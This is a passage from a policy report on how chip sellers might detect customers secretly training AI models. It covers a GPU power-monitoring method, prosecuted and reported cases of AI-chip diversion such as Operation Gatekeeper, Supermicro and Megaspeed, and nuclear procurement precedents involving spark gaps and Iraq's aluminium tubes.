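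Kimpson's own method is better suited to clearing customers because it starts from the work they declare. The checker records the GPU's current during that work and later flags anything that looks different, so the method needs no examples of training to learn from. Kimpson tested it on an H200 with generating replies, reading prompts and standing idle as the declared work. It flagged 0.6% of the five-second windows of reply generation and 0.1% of the idle windows, compared with at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including disguised training.

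He then ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm only if it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It still detected every episode with stricter and looser thresholds. However, only about half an hour of the declared work was reply generation, too little to establish how often a busy service would cause false alarms.

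For the studio, the provider would record several typical rendering jobs and then check that the GPUs kept doing similar work. The recordings should cover several days. When Kimpson used recordings from about four minutes of a single day, the method flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

An alarm would mean only that the studio was doing something it had not declared. In Kimpson's test, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and when he left prompt-reading out of the recordings, the method flagged all the prompt-reading. If the studio began simulating water without declaring it, the alarm would probably go off even though nobody was training a model. The provider should first ask whether the list of declared work was complete, and record the new work if the studio's explanation holds up.

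The provider also has to make sure that the monitor works, because a faulty one can miss training. Kimpson recommends supervising the original recordings, then running known training similar to what the monitor is meant to catch and checking whether it raises an alarm. He has tested the method on only one GPU and one small language model. A studio with dozens of rendering tools would have far more to record, and he did not test how the amount would grow.

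## Prosecuted and reported cases of diverted AI chips

Criminal cases show how some dishonest orders for AI chips looked to the sellers. In November 2026 the US Departments of Justice and Commerce counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Singapore and Taiwan have also brought charges.

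Most of the detail comes from prosecutors, and a court could still reject some of it. Two men and one company in the cases below have pleaded guilty, which amounts to a conviction. The rest is allegation or press reporting. US authorities have announced no charges against Megaspeed, the best-known company involved.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million in Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* adds that the orders went to a North Carolina supplier, that Hsu's side paid $53 million, and that prosecutors think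 about $50 million worth of chips reached China.

Hsu falsified documents about what the goods were and who would receive them. The department's account includes no false statement about what the GPUs would compute. If the supplier had asked about that, Hsu could have given many plausible answers, since H100s suit most AI work.

Other checks looked more promising. Covering Katy mentions a fake address, which the supplier could have looked up if it was on the order. More than $50 million came from China, but it went to Hsu and Hao Global, so the supplier may have seen only payments from a Texas company. The supplier could also have asked which data centre had enough power available for the orders. At an assumed $30,000 each, $160 million buys about 5,300 GPUs, and the servers to hold them would draw nearly 7 megawatts.

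US authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. The Justice Department named the investigating agencies but did not explain in its announcement what first made them suspicious. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing due in February 2026. In December 2025 the department announced charges against two more men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. Yuan was chief executive of the US subsidiary of a large IT company based in Beijing. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates got GPUs by claiming the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no licence.

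### The Singapore fraud charges

Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip-off, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). In February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. The Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025) announced that three men would face charges the next day. Prosecutors told a court that the case involves US$390 million of transactions, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025).

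Prosecutors accuse Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, who worked at the technology company Aperia Cloud Services, of deceiving the server makers Dell and Supermicro about who would end up with the servers (Singapore Law Watch, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*). They accuse the third man, Li Ming, of telling Supermicro in 2023 that the end user would be Luxuriate Your Life, a company he controlled (Singapore Law Watch, *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*). In April 2026 they charged Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of Aperia International, alleging that she conspired with Wei and Woon to tell Dell that Aperia International would be the end user (Singapore Police Force, *Fourth Individual Charged in Relation to the Case Involving Fraud*, 2026).

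The servers went on to Malaysia. Singapore minister K Shanmugam said investigators did not know for certain whether the servers stayed there, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*. Singapore media have linked the case to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, but Shanmugam did not.

An order from Aperia probably looked ordinary to Dell, because a cloud company needs servers. The name "Luxuriate Your Life" is some reason to ask what the buyer does, though many honest companies have names unrelated to their business. In both cases the alleged lie was about the end user, so the seller's best chance of detecting it was to find out where the servers would run and check that they arrived there.

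### Supermicro and "Company-1"

The largest charged case involves about $2.5 billion of servers. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with an American server maker: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). The department does not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirms that the three were associated with Supermicro and says the company is not a defendant.

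Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a Southeast Asian company, which they call Company-1, to order servers in 2024 and 2025 as if for its own use. The real buyers were allegedly in China. According to the indictment, at least $510 million worth of the servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. Liaw has not pleaded guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

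Company-1 grew very quickly as a customer. Fortune (2026), citing the indictment, reports that it was Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million of revenue. The alleged total for 2024 and 2025 is about 25 times that. When the US government announced new export restrictions that would start on 13 May 2025, Liaw allegedly texted an executive at Company-1 that they needed to speed up the orders. A rush before a new restriction is a weak sign because honest customers also stock up.

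Company-1's claim that it was storing the servers in rented warehouses was a stronger sign. A company that buys AI servers for its own use normally wants to switch them on quickly, because newer models soon make them less valuable. The quantity makes long storage even stranger. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that, in a separate case, Taiwanese authorities charged several people in August 2026 over 74 servers worth roughly $40 million, or about $540,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion buys about 4,600 servers, which would need at least 46 megawatts. Supermicro could have asked to see the data centre that would supply that power.

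The people best placed to notice these warning signs were allegedly running the scheme. Prosecutors claim that the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records to get Supermicro's internal approval for the orders. Red-flag lists are written for sellers who want to know the truth, and a compliance team can't act on signs that sales staff hide from it.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, based in Singapore, joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme in 2023. Its declared purpose for buying Nvidia chips was to rent them out as a commercial cloud service, which fits almost any order for AI servers. An investigation published in October 2025 claimed that Megaspeed had helped move around $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Megaspeed denies breaking any law.

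The US Commerce Department became suspicious of Megaspeed in 2024 through its own monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that one sign was Megaspeed importing more chips than seemed to fit in its disclosed data centres. Department investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singapore's police.

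World Trade Scanner's copy of the *New York Times* article *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that Nvidia's compliance team found that Megaspeed was wholly owned by a company based outside China with no Chinese shareholders. But in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Cotton's office (2025) described Megaspeed as a spin-off from 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a list of current shareholders may not show a company's origins.

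The *New York Times* later reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the no-sell decision. Nvidia says the Commerce Department gave permission. Speedmatrix could import the chips into Malaysia without a permit, but since July 2025 it would have needed one to export them. The Malaysian trade ministry never granted one and is checking whether any chips left the country, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*.

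On 23 November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not find that any diversion had happened (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review its GPU inventory. MSFusion, another of the seven, denies any ownership link with Megaspeed (*Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*).

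A customer's absence from the Entity List is weak evidence that the customer is safe. Megaspeed was not on the list before that day, although US officials had been investigating it for two years. The additions that day were the first since October 2025, and the government has held back from listing more than 100 other companies that officials flagged as security risks, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*.

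### Chinese customers in data centres abroad

Some reporting on Megaspeed concerns chips that allegedly never reached China. The *New York Times* reported in November 2026 that Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. YTL Power, whose group runs the data centre, calls the claim speculative and unsubstantiated.

If the report is true, Alibaba may have used the chips lawfully. Under BIS's disputed reading of its 2023 rule, the supplier would have needed a licence only if Alibaba was the chips' main user. Alibaba could also have rented the chips without training a model on them.

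Alibaba's involvement was not entirely hidden. GZERO Media reports that Megaspeed had named Alibaba as one of its "anchor partners", which would have given a seller reason to expect a large Chinese customer.

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, is a clearer example of open training. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that the company had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs in an Indonesian data centre. This appears to have been lawful at the time, as long as the work had no military-intelligence or weapons use. The order was for AI, the data centre's owner knew who the customer was, and the chips stayed in Indonesia, so a seller who treated the order as concealed training would have raised a false alarm.

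The same arrangement would probably need a licence today, because it involves three times as many GPUs as the roughly 750 H100s that BIS's November 2026 rule allows restricted companies, and Blackwell GPUs are faster. The rule could also affect A201, a planned Malaysian data centre, although planning it does not in itself break the law. The *New York Times* expects A201 to open in 2027 and serve a large Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

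Politicians often discuss smuggling chips and renting them remotely together. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, listed remote access alongside smuggling as a way to "evade or outright violate" US controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Sellers need to distinguish the two, because a Chinese company that signs a contract in its own name has not hidden its identity, even if Congress objects to the contract.

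### What visits, certificates and audits found

Sellers did carry out checks in several of these cases. In December 2024, The Information reported that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia, after the Commerce Department asked how Nvidia's chips were reaching China (relayed in Business Reporter's *US asks Nvidia to investigate how its chips ended up in China*). Company-1's alleged $510 million of diverted servers shipped in spring 2025.

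| Check | Date | Reported result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS inspection of Megaspeed | June 2025 | Not announced | Criminal investigation |
| Supermicro's audit of Company-1 | August 2025 | Dummy servers in a warehouse, according to prosecutors | Charges in March 2026 |
| Nvidia's ownership check on Megaspeed | By October 2025 | No Chinese shareholders | Entity List, November 2026 |
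| Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed | Up to December 2025 | No evidence of diversion | Entity List, November 2026 |
| Commerce Department inspection of Company-1 | December 2025 | Dummy servers again, according to prosecutors | Charges in March 2026 |

Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of dummy servers (non-working replicas) for Supermicro's auditors, then reused some for the government's inspection. The Justice Department did not disclose in its announcement whether either group of inspectors was deceived. Asking to see a few randomly chosen servers running would have been a much better test than counting boxes.

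Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs in Megaspeed's data centres, far fewer than Megaspeed had imported, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Nvidia said it had also inspected separate warehouses. In November 2025 it stated that the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". In December it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and planned another visit, but an Nvidia official would not say whether the number in storage matched the shortfall.

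Nvidia may have been right, since US authorities haven't charged Megaspeed and the warehouses could have held the missing GPUs on the days of the visits. But GZERO Media reports that servers Megaspeed also allegedly bought ended up at a technology company in Shanghai. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of lying when he said he had counted all of Megaspeed's chips. Huang has maintained that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted any and that Nvidia complied with the law.

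Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use them and to accept in-person inspections, but GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Supermicro often leave these checks to local sales staff, who have an incentive to sell. GZERO also cites *New York Times* reporting that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

After hearing from Nvidia's general counsel, House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast said the company probably had controls fit for a maker of video game chips. According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), Huang told the Senate that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". In November, shortly before the hearing, Nvidia had announced a committee on national security and export controls. Supermicro cut ties with the three defendants. In August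 2026, it announced that an independent review had found that its current senior managers had not known about the alleged scheme.

A buyer's signed statement can help prosecutors even if the seller doesn't catch the lie. Singapore's prosecutors charged the men with fraud over what they allegedly told Dell and Supermicro about the end user, and Shanmugam described the case as independent of US export controls. If the sellers had never asked, there might have been no false statement to prosecute.

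### Identity, quantity and specification

| | Gatekeeper | Singapore | Company-1 | Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Two guilty pleas (Hsu and his company), two others charged | Four people charged | One guilty plea, two others charged | Under investigation, no charges |
| False or doubtful end user | Yes | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged |
| Address or site | Fake address reported | None reported | Warehouse instead of a data centre | Much hardware in warehouses |
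| Ownership | Yuan headed the US subsidiary of a Beijing-based company | Li allegedly controlled the named end user | None reported | Reported origin in a Chinese state-owned company |
| Size of orders | $160 million in eight months | $390 million | $2.5 billion in two years | Around $2 billion |
| More chips than known sites could hold | None reported | None reported | None reported | Yes, according to US officials |
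| Hardware unsuited to declared purpose | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

None of these cases is known to have depended on a specification that didn't fit the declared purpose. Megaspeed comes closest, with a mismatch between the number of chips and the space to run them. Like Company-1's warehouses, that mismatch is good evidence that some chips may be elsewhere, but not that anyone is training a model on them.

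The main reason is probably that these buyers had no need to lie about the purpose. The alleged customers in China wanted the same AI servers that a cloud company in Singapore or Malaysia would buy, so the order fitted the cover story. Someone comparing Company-1's servers with the needs of an AI data centre would have found no mismatch. By contrast, the furniture-shop company described earlier has a genuine identity, but its purpose is in doubt.

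The buyer's identity was the main warning sign in these cases, but the seller often needed to look beyond the name on the order. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation of Chinese-owned companies in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Their American addresses would have reassured a seller who did not check who owned them. Whether any of those deals broke the law depends on the recipient, the chips and the date.

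### The cases nobody caught

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, according to the blog A Plebe's Site (*Chip Smuggling*, 2026). This could be as much as a third of China's AI computing capacity. The estimate is very uncertain, but even its low end is far higher than the total in the criminal cases.

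The three charged cases above and the Taiwanese one involve about $3.1 billion of hardware. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal authorities arrested a California company owner in October 2026 and accuse him of helping to smuggle $300 million of servers to China. The five cases total $3.4 billion, which would buy about 113,000 H100-equivalents at an assumed $30,000 each. Even if every server reached China, that would be 39% of Epoch's low estimate and 7% of its high one.

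Most smuggled chips therefore probably came from orders that no prosecutor has described, and those orders may have looked different from the known ones. Suppose 50 of 100 diverted orders have a suspicious address. Investigators who start by checking addresses might catch 20 of those 50 and only 2 of the others. A suspicious address would then appear in 20 of the 22 known cases, or 91%, although only half of the diverted orders had one.

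The public record also omits orders that sellers refused. If a salesperson put Company-1's questions to another buyer and the buyer went away, the order would never become a diversion case. The record is therefore biased towards sellers who missed the red flags, and it can't be used to work out how often spotting them prevents diversion.

The cases also provide no data on how many honest orders had the same signs. Nvidia described Megaspeed as "a small commercial cloud, like many other companies throughout the world". If that description is fair, many legitimate companies also rent out GPUs in Southeast Asia, have grown quickly since 2023 and keep some hardware in storage while they wait for a building. To calculate a likelihood ratio, a seller would need to know how common each sign is among legitimate companies, and prosecutors have no reason to collect that figure.

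A company that gives its real name and lies only about its purpose is especially unlikely to appear in these records. If it isn't a restricted party and keeps the chips where it said it would, hiding a training run may break no export rule. The absence of such cases therefore doesn't show whether concealed training is common or has never happened.

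## Two nuclear procurement cases: a correct suspicion and a mistaken one

The closest precedents for judging a buyer by whether the hardware suits its declared purpose come from nuclear trade, since none of the known AI-chip prosecutions depended on such a mismatch. Many parts for a nuclear weapons programme also have civilian uses, and investigators have long compared what a buyer orders with what the stated civilian use requires. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate their nuclear export rules, has kept a list of such "dual-use" goods since 1992. The list defines many of them by size or performance. For example, it covers high-strength aluminium tubes only if they are more than 75 mm wide, and triggered spark gaps, a kind of electrical switch, only if they are fast and carry enough current.

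Buyers of nuclear goods also lie about who they are. In a 2020 order, the Bureau of Industry and Security described a procurement scheme, active since at least 2014, whose members sometimes named other Pakistani organisations as end users to hide the involvement of the country's atomic energy commission. As in most of the chip cases, comparing the goods with their stated use would not necessarily have exposed the lie. That comparison was much more useful in 2003, when a trader ordered spark gaps supposedly for a hospital, but it badly misled US intelligence agencies when they tried to work out why Iraq wanted aluminium tubes.

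### 200 switches for one hospital

A triggered spark gap is a switch that releases an intense electrical pulse at a precisely controlled moment. Mother Jones' *The Middleman* (2005) describes one as a cylinder on a small black box that would fit in a raincoat pocket. Hospitals use these switches in lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones. The same switches can detonate nuclear weapons, so the United States requires a licence to export them to Pakistan.

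In June 2003 Humayun Khan, a businessman in Islamabad, asked Asher Karni, who ran an electronics trading company in Cape Town, to find triggered spark gaps for a customer in Pakistan. The U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005) recounts that Karni first approached the French sales representative of the manufacturer, PerkinElmer of Massachusetts. The representative quoted a price but told Karni that the goods needed a US export licence, and that he would have to certify that they would stay in South Africa and have no nuclear use. Karni at first declined to go on, but Khan persuaded him to keep looking, and he turned to a broker in New Jersey.

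Around 1 August, the New Jersey company sent PerkinElmer a purchase order for 200 spark gaps, with a South African hospital as the end user. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges*, the manufacturer confirmed that a hospital would normally order five or six. AP's *Israeli Man charged with smuggling nuclear triggers to Pakistan ordered released* (2004) cites experts who thought that even the largest hospital would need only about six. At five or six each, 200 spark gaps would have supplied 33 to 40 hospitals.

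In July, an anonymous source had already told agents from the Commerce Department and the immigration and customs service that Karni was trying to get 200 spark gaps through the New Jersey broker and send them to Pakistan. AP reports that the source was in South Africa and also supplied shipping details and copies of Karni's correspondence. The agents went to PerkinElmer, which agreed to disable the spark gaps before supplying them.

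In October, the agents tracked the first 66 from the United States to Cape Town, then through the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan. In December, they searched the broker's offices while South African police searched Karni's. The agents arrested Karni on 1 January 2004 at Denver airport, where he had arrived for a ski holiday.

Karni pleaded guilty to five charges, which also covered other restricted goods such as oscilloscopes that can help develop nuclear weapons. The guideline range was 87 to 108 months in prison, but the judge gave him 36 because he had helped the investigators. A grand jury indicted Khan in April 2005. Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) alleged that Khan had falsely claimed a medical use, and noted that he was still in Pakistan.

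The suspicion was correct in that the hospital was a false end user and the goods went to Pakistan without a licence. It is less certain whether anyone there meant to put them in a nuclear weapon. Mother Jones reported that Khan had close ties to Pakistan's military, but a US official quoted by Dawn in January 2004 said investigators were still trying to find out where the devices had ended up and who was behind the purchase.

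The tip about Karni came before the purchase order, so the quantity ordered did not expose him, but it would still have been a very strong red flag. A lithotripter manufacturer or medical distributor might legitimately need 200 spark gaps, but a single hospital would not, and anyone who works with the machines could have told the seller so. Even the first shipment of 66 was 11 times a normal order.

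### Why Iraq's tubes looked nuclear

In early 2001, US intelligence agencies learned of an Iraqi plan to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong, according to The New York Times. Authorities in the Middle East seized a shipment. National Review quotes an account in which an Iraqi agent tried to get the tubes released by claiming they were for making racing-car parts in Lebanon. UN sanctions barred Iraq from buying the tubes for any purpose, so Iraq had a reason to lie about them whatever it planned to make.

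The CIA thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed inside a cylinder called a rotor. The slightly heavier type of uranium moves outwards, which lets engineers separate it from the type needed for a bomb. The rotor has to be strong and precisely made, or it will break apart.

The tubes were made of a hard aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. They were 81 mm across with walls 3.3 mm thick, according to Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, a compilation of extracts from official reports and news articles. Iraq had also asked for tight tolerances, so each tube could differ only slightly from the specified dimensions.

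The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, a chapter of the 2005 report by the presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, describes the argument that followed. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) judged that the tubes' material, dimensions, cost and tolerances far exceeded what any non-nuclear use required. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, thought they were "highly unlikely" to be for rockets. In October 2002, most US intelligence agencies agreed in a joint assessment that the tubes were "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme.

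The Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, disagreed. It thought Iraq more likely wanted the tubes for the Nasser 81, an artillery rocket 81 mm in diameter. The table combines the department's objections with facts the commission later found.

| Feature | Argument for centrifuges | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Suggested a nuclear use | Iraq had declared the same alloy in its rockets in 1996, and 14 other countries made rockets with it |
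| Dimensions | Resembled old centrifuge designs | Identical to the tubes in Iraq's own rockets, including the wall thickness |
| Tolerances | Too tight for rockets | Looser than Iraq had used for centrifuges, and inexperienced engineers often over-specify when they copy a design |
| Price | Up to $17.50 each, a sign of high priority | A US manufacturer quoted $19.27, even without the tight tolerances |

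The centrifuge comparison had basic errors. *Technical Difficulties* (Levi, 2004) describes the CIA's claim, in a June 2001 document, that the tubes matched a 1950s centrifuge designed by Gernot Zippe. The DIA later said the walls of Zippe's rotor were 2.8 mm thick, but they were about 1 mm. For the tubes' length and thickness, the agencies pointed instead to the Beams centrifuge from the 1940s, which no country had ever made work on a significant scale. The tubes therefore resembled one design in diameter and another in length and thickness, but matched neither.

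The CIA argued more convincingly that the old aluminium designs, though not ideal, were the only ones Iraq had managed to build without extensive foreign help. After the initial tests, every agency, including the Energy Department, accepted that it was possible to make centrifuges from the tubes.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, part of the Energy Department, found that using the tubes in centrifuges would be possible but inefficient. A prototype that Iraq had built before the 1991 Gulf War could separate four to five times as much uranium as a centrifuge made from one of these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the less efficient centrifuges to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. But the WMD Commission notes that Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly developing a bomb had ever run that many.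 *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) also puts the total sought at over 100,000. Such a large quantity is easier to explain if the tubes were for rockets, since an army uses each rocket only once.

### How the analysts missed the rocket

Levi writes that the National Ground Intelligence Center compared the tubes with two American rockets, the Mark-40 and Mark-66, and found large differences. The center didn't compare them with the Iraqi rocket, the Nasser 81. Its two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the Nasser 81's dimensions, although the Energy Department had published them within the government in August 2001.

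The Nasser 81 was a copy of an Italian rocket called the Medusa. A CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications to see whether the tubes might be for rockets. In early September 2002, the CIA rejected the idea because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The agency also kept the Energy Department out of one of its technical studies. Levi quotes the CIA's centrifuge expert explaining to the Senate that "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

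The analysts had some reason to distrust Iraq. After the 1991 war, they discovered that its nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had thought, and they were afraid of missing another. But their distrust made their theory almost impossible to disprove. When Iraq explained that the tubes were for rockets, the National Ground Intelligence Center called the explanation "a poorly disguised cover story" and took it as a sign of a hidden centrifuge programme.

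That reasoning fails the likelihood-ratio test. Iraq would almost certainly have said the tubes were for rockets if they were, and might or might not have said so if they were for centrifuges. Iraq was therefore at least as likely to give that explanation if it was true as if it was false, so the explanation could not have made the centrifuge theory more likely.

### What the investigations found

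The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated what the tubes were for after its inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. Its preliminary view in January 2003 was that they were "not directly suitable" for enriching uranium but were consistent with use in ordinary artillery rockets, The Washington Post (2003) reported. In March, about two weeks before the US-led invasion, the IAEA's head told the UN Security Council that he had no evidence Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets.

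Three US investigations later came to much the same conclusion. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in July 2004 that the information the agencies already had pointed to rockets. The Robb-Silberman commission called the question "largely a technical one" that the agencies could and should have answered correctly. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons after the invasion, judged that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. It also reported in *Nuclear* that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and that it had found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it.

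The Survey Group also investigated why Iraq wanted such precise tubes. Some Iraqis told investigators that the rockets had been inaccurate and tighter specifications were meant to fix this. According to another account, a military committee went back to the original Italian design after years of improvised changes, then set stricter requirements. Rockets had also misfired because of corrosion in badly stored tubes, which could explain why Iraq asked for a protective coating and careful packing.

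The CIA was partly right, because the rockets probably did not need such precise tubes. Iraq had previously made the rockets with tubes that fell short of the new standard, and shortly before the war it accepted lower-quality tubes from its own factories. The Survey Group attributed much of the excess precision to fear and bureaucracy. The head of Iraq's military industries demanded quick results, so engineers tightened the specifications without learning why the rockets missed. Some did so to appear to be addressing the problem.

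The Energy Department was right about the tubes but wrong about the nuclear programme. It agreed with most other agencies that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, relying on evidence other than the tubes, including reports about uranium from Niger that came from forged documents. One of its analysts admitted to the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict that view. The department's expertise qualified it to judge whether a tube suited a centrifuge, but much less to judge what Iraq's government intended.

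### Why one suspicion held up

| Question | Spark gaps | Aluminium tubes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the buyer give a false purpose? | Yes | Yes, according to the racing-car account |
| What seemed excessive? | The quantity | Mainly the tolerances |
| Who could judge the innocent use? | The manufacturer or a hospital | Someone who knew Iraq's rockets |
| What did they know? | A hospital orders five or six | Iraq already used identical tubes in rockets |
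| Did the goods suit the suspected use? | Yes | Only with substantial changes |
| What other evidence was there? | A tip-off, correspondence and a tracked shipment | Thin and partly wrong reports |

Both buyers apparently lied about the purpose, but only the spark-gap order gave investigators good reason to suspect a nuclear purchase. A false declaration suggests that the buyer is hiding something, but it is poor evidence of a nuclear purpose if the law also bans the non-nuclear use, as the sanctions on Iraq did.

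An excessive quantity was also harder to explain than an excessive specification. A hospital that bought 200 spark gaps would pay for more than 190 it didn't need. A nervous engineer can tighten a tolerance by changing one number on a drawing, and judging by the American price quote, the result need not be expensive. Honest buyers probably over-specify far more often than they over-order, so an excessive specification has a much lower likelihood ratio.

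The agents in the Karni case could also test their theory by tracking the spark gaps. If the spark gaps had stayed at a hospital in South Africa, that would have undermined the theory. The CIA refused to collect the Medusa data, which could have undermined the centrifuge theory.

### Applying the lessons to chip orders

A seller with a suspicious order should ask a specialist in the declared use. For the film-rendering order described earlier, this would be an engineer who runs a studio's rendering machines. An AI researcher could confirm that the cluster can train a large model, but the seller already knows that, just as every US agency knew someone could make centrifuges from the tubes. The specialist also has to know the right kind of product. The Army's analysts were the official experts on rockets, but they were confidently wrong because they had not looked at the rocket in question.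 So a seller should also ask what the specialist is comparing the order with.

The seller can also look for an existing product with the same specification. If the film studio's order matches a cluster that other studios have bought for rendering, it probably fits its stated purpose. If it matches the manufacturer's standard AI design, the studio may have copied that design without understanding it. The seller should compare the order with what similar customers use, because a small studio's needs may differ from a national laboratory's as much as Iraq's rockets differed from American ones.

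The buyer of a computing cluster may likewise over-specify it out of caution or by copying an existing specification. An engineer at a start-up may worry more about being blamed for a slow network than about overspending, especially if investors are paying. The seller can ask who chose the specification and what problem it was meant to solve.

The suspected purpose needs the same scrutiny as the declared one. Oak Ridge's calculation was useful because it assessed the centrifuge theory as a real engineering project and found that it made little sense. A seller who suspects concealed training can likewise ask whether someone planning to train a large model would place this order. An order for thousands of GPUs with no fast network between them may be strange for the declared purpose and still be a poor choice for training. The film studio's order would be well suited to training, which makes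 that suspicion more reasonable than the suspicion about the tubes.

### Where chips differ from nuclear parts

Spark gaps had few civilian buyers, and hospitals bought them in very small numbers. Nvidia sells millions of data-centre GPUs a year to customers in almost every industry, so a large order is not unusual in itself. The difference is smaller for the biggest clusters, because far fewer customers ask for 4,000 GPUs on one network than for a few dozen. Sales staff already talk to most customers who want clusters that large, so consulting a specialist would add little to the cost of the deal.

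A more serious difference is that GPUs are general-purpose. A spark-gap manufacturer can say how many spark gaps a hospital normally orders without knowing anything about its plans, but a GPU seller has no normal order size for a company running a chatbot. The suspected use is also harder to rule out. Iraq's tubes would have made poor centrifuges, which was good evidence that it wanted them for something else, but H100s are very good at training AI models whatever their owner wants them for.

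Chips also change much faster than rockets or centrifuges. The rocket that Iraq declared in 1996 had the same dimensions as the tubes it tried to buy in 2001, and the centrifuge designs in the dispute were about half a century old, so an analyst who looked up the right document would have found it still accurate. Nvidia releases a new generation of data-centre GPUs every year or two, and a rule about which chips suit scientific simulation can quickly go out of date, as the B300's weak 64-bit arithmetic shows. A seller's specialist has to know what customers are buying this year, and a new product may not have any legitimate orders to compare with yet.

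Finally, once a factory has made a tube into a rocket, the tube can't be used in a centrifuge, so an inspector who finds the rocket has largely settled what the tube is for. But a GPU can render a film and train a model on the same day, so a specialist's confirmation of how it is being used may not hold for long.

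## False alarms and their cost to ordinary customers

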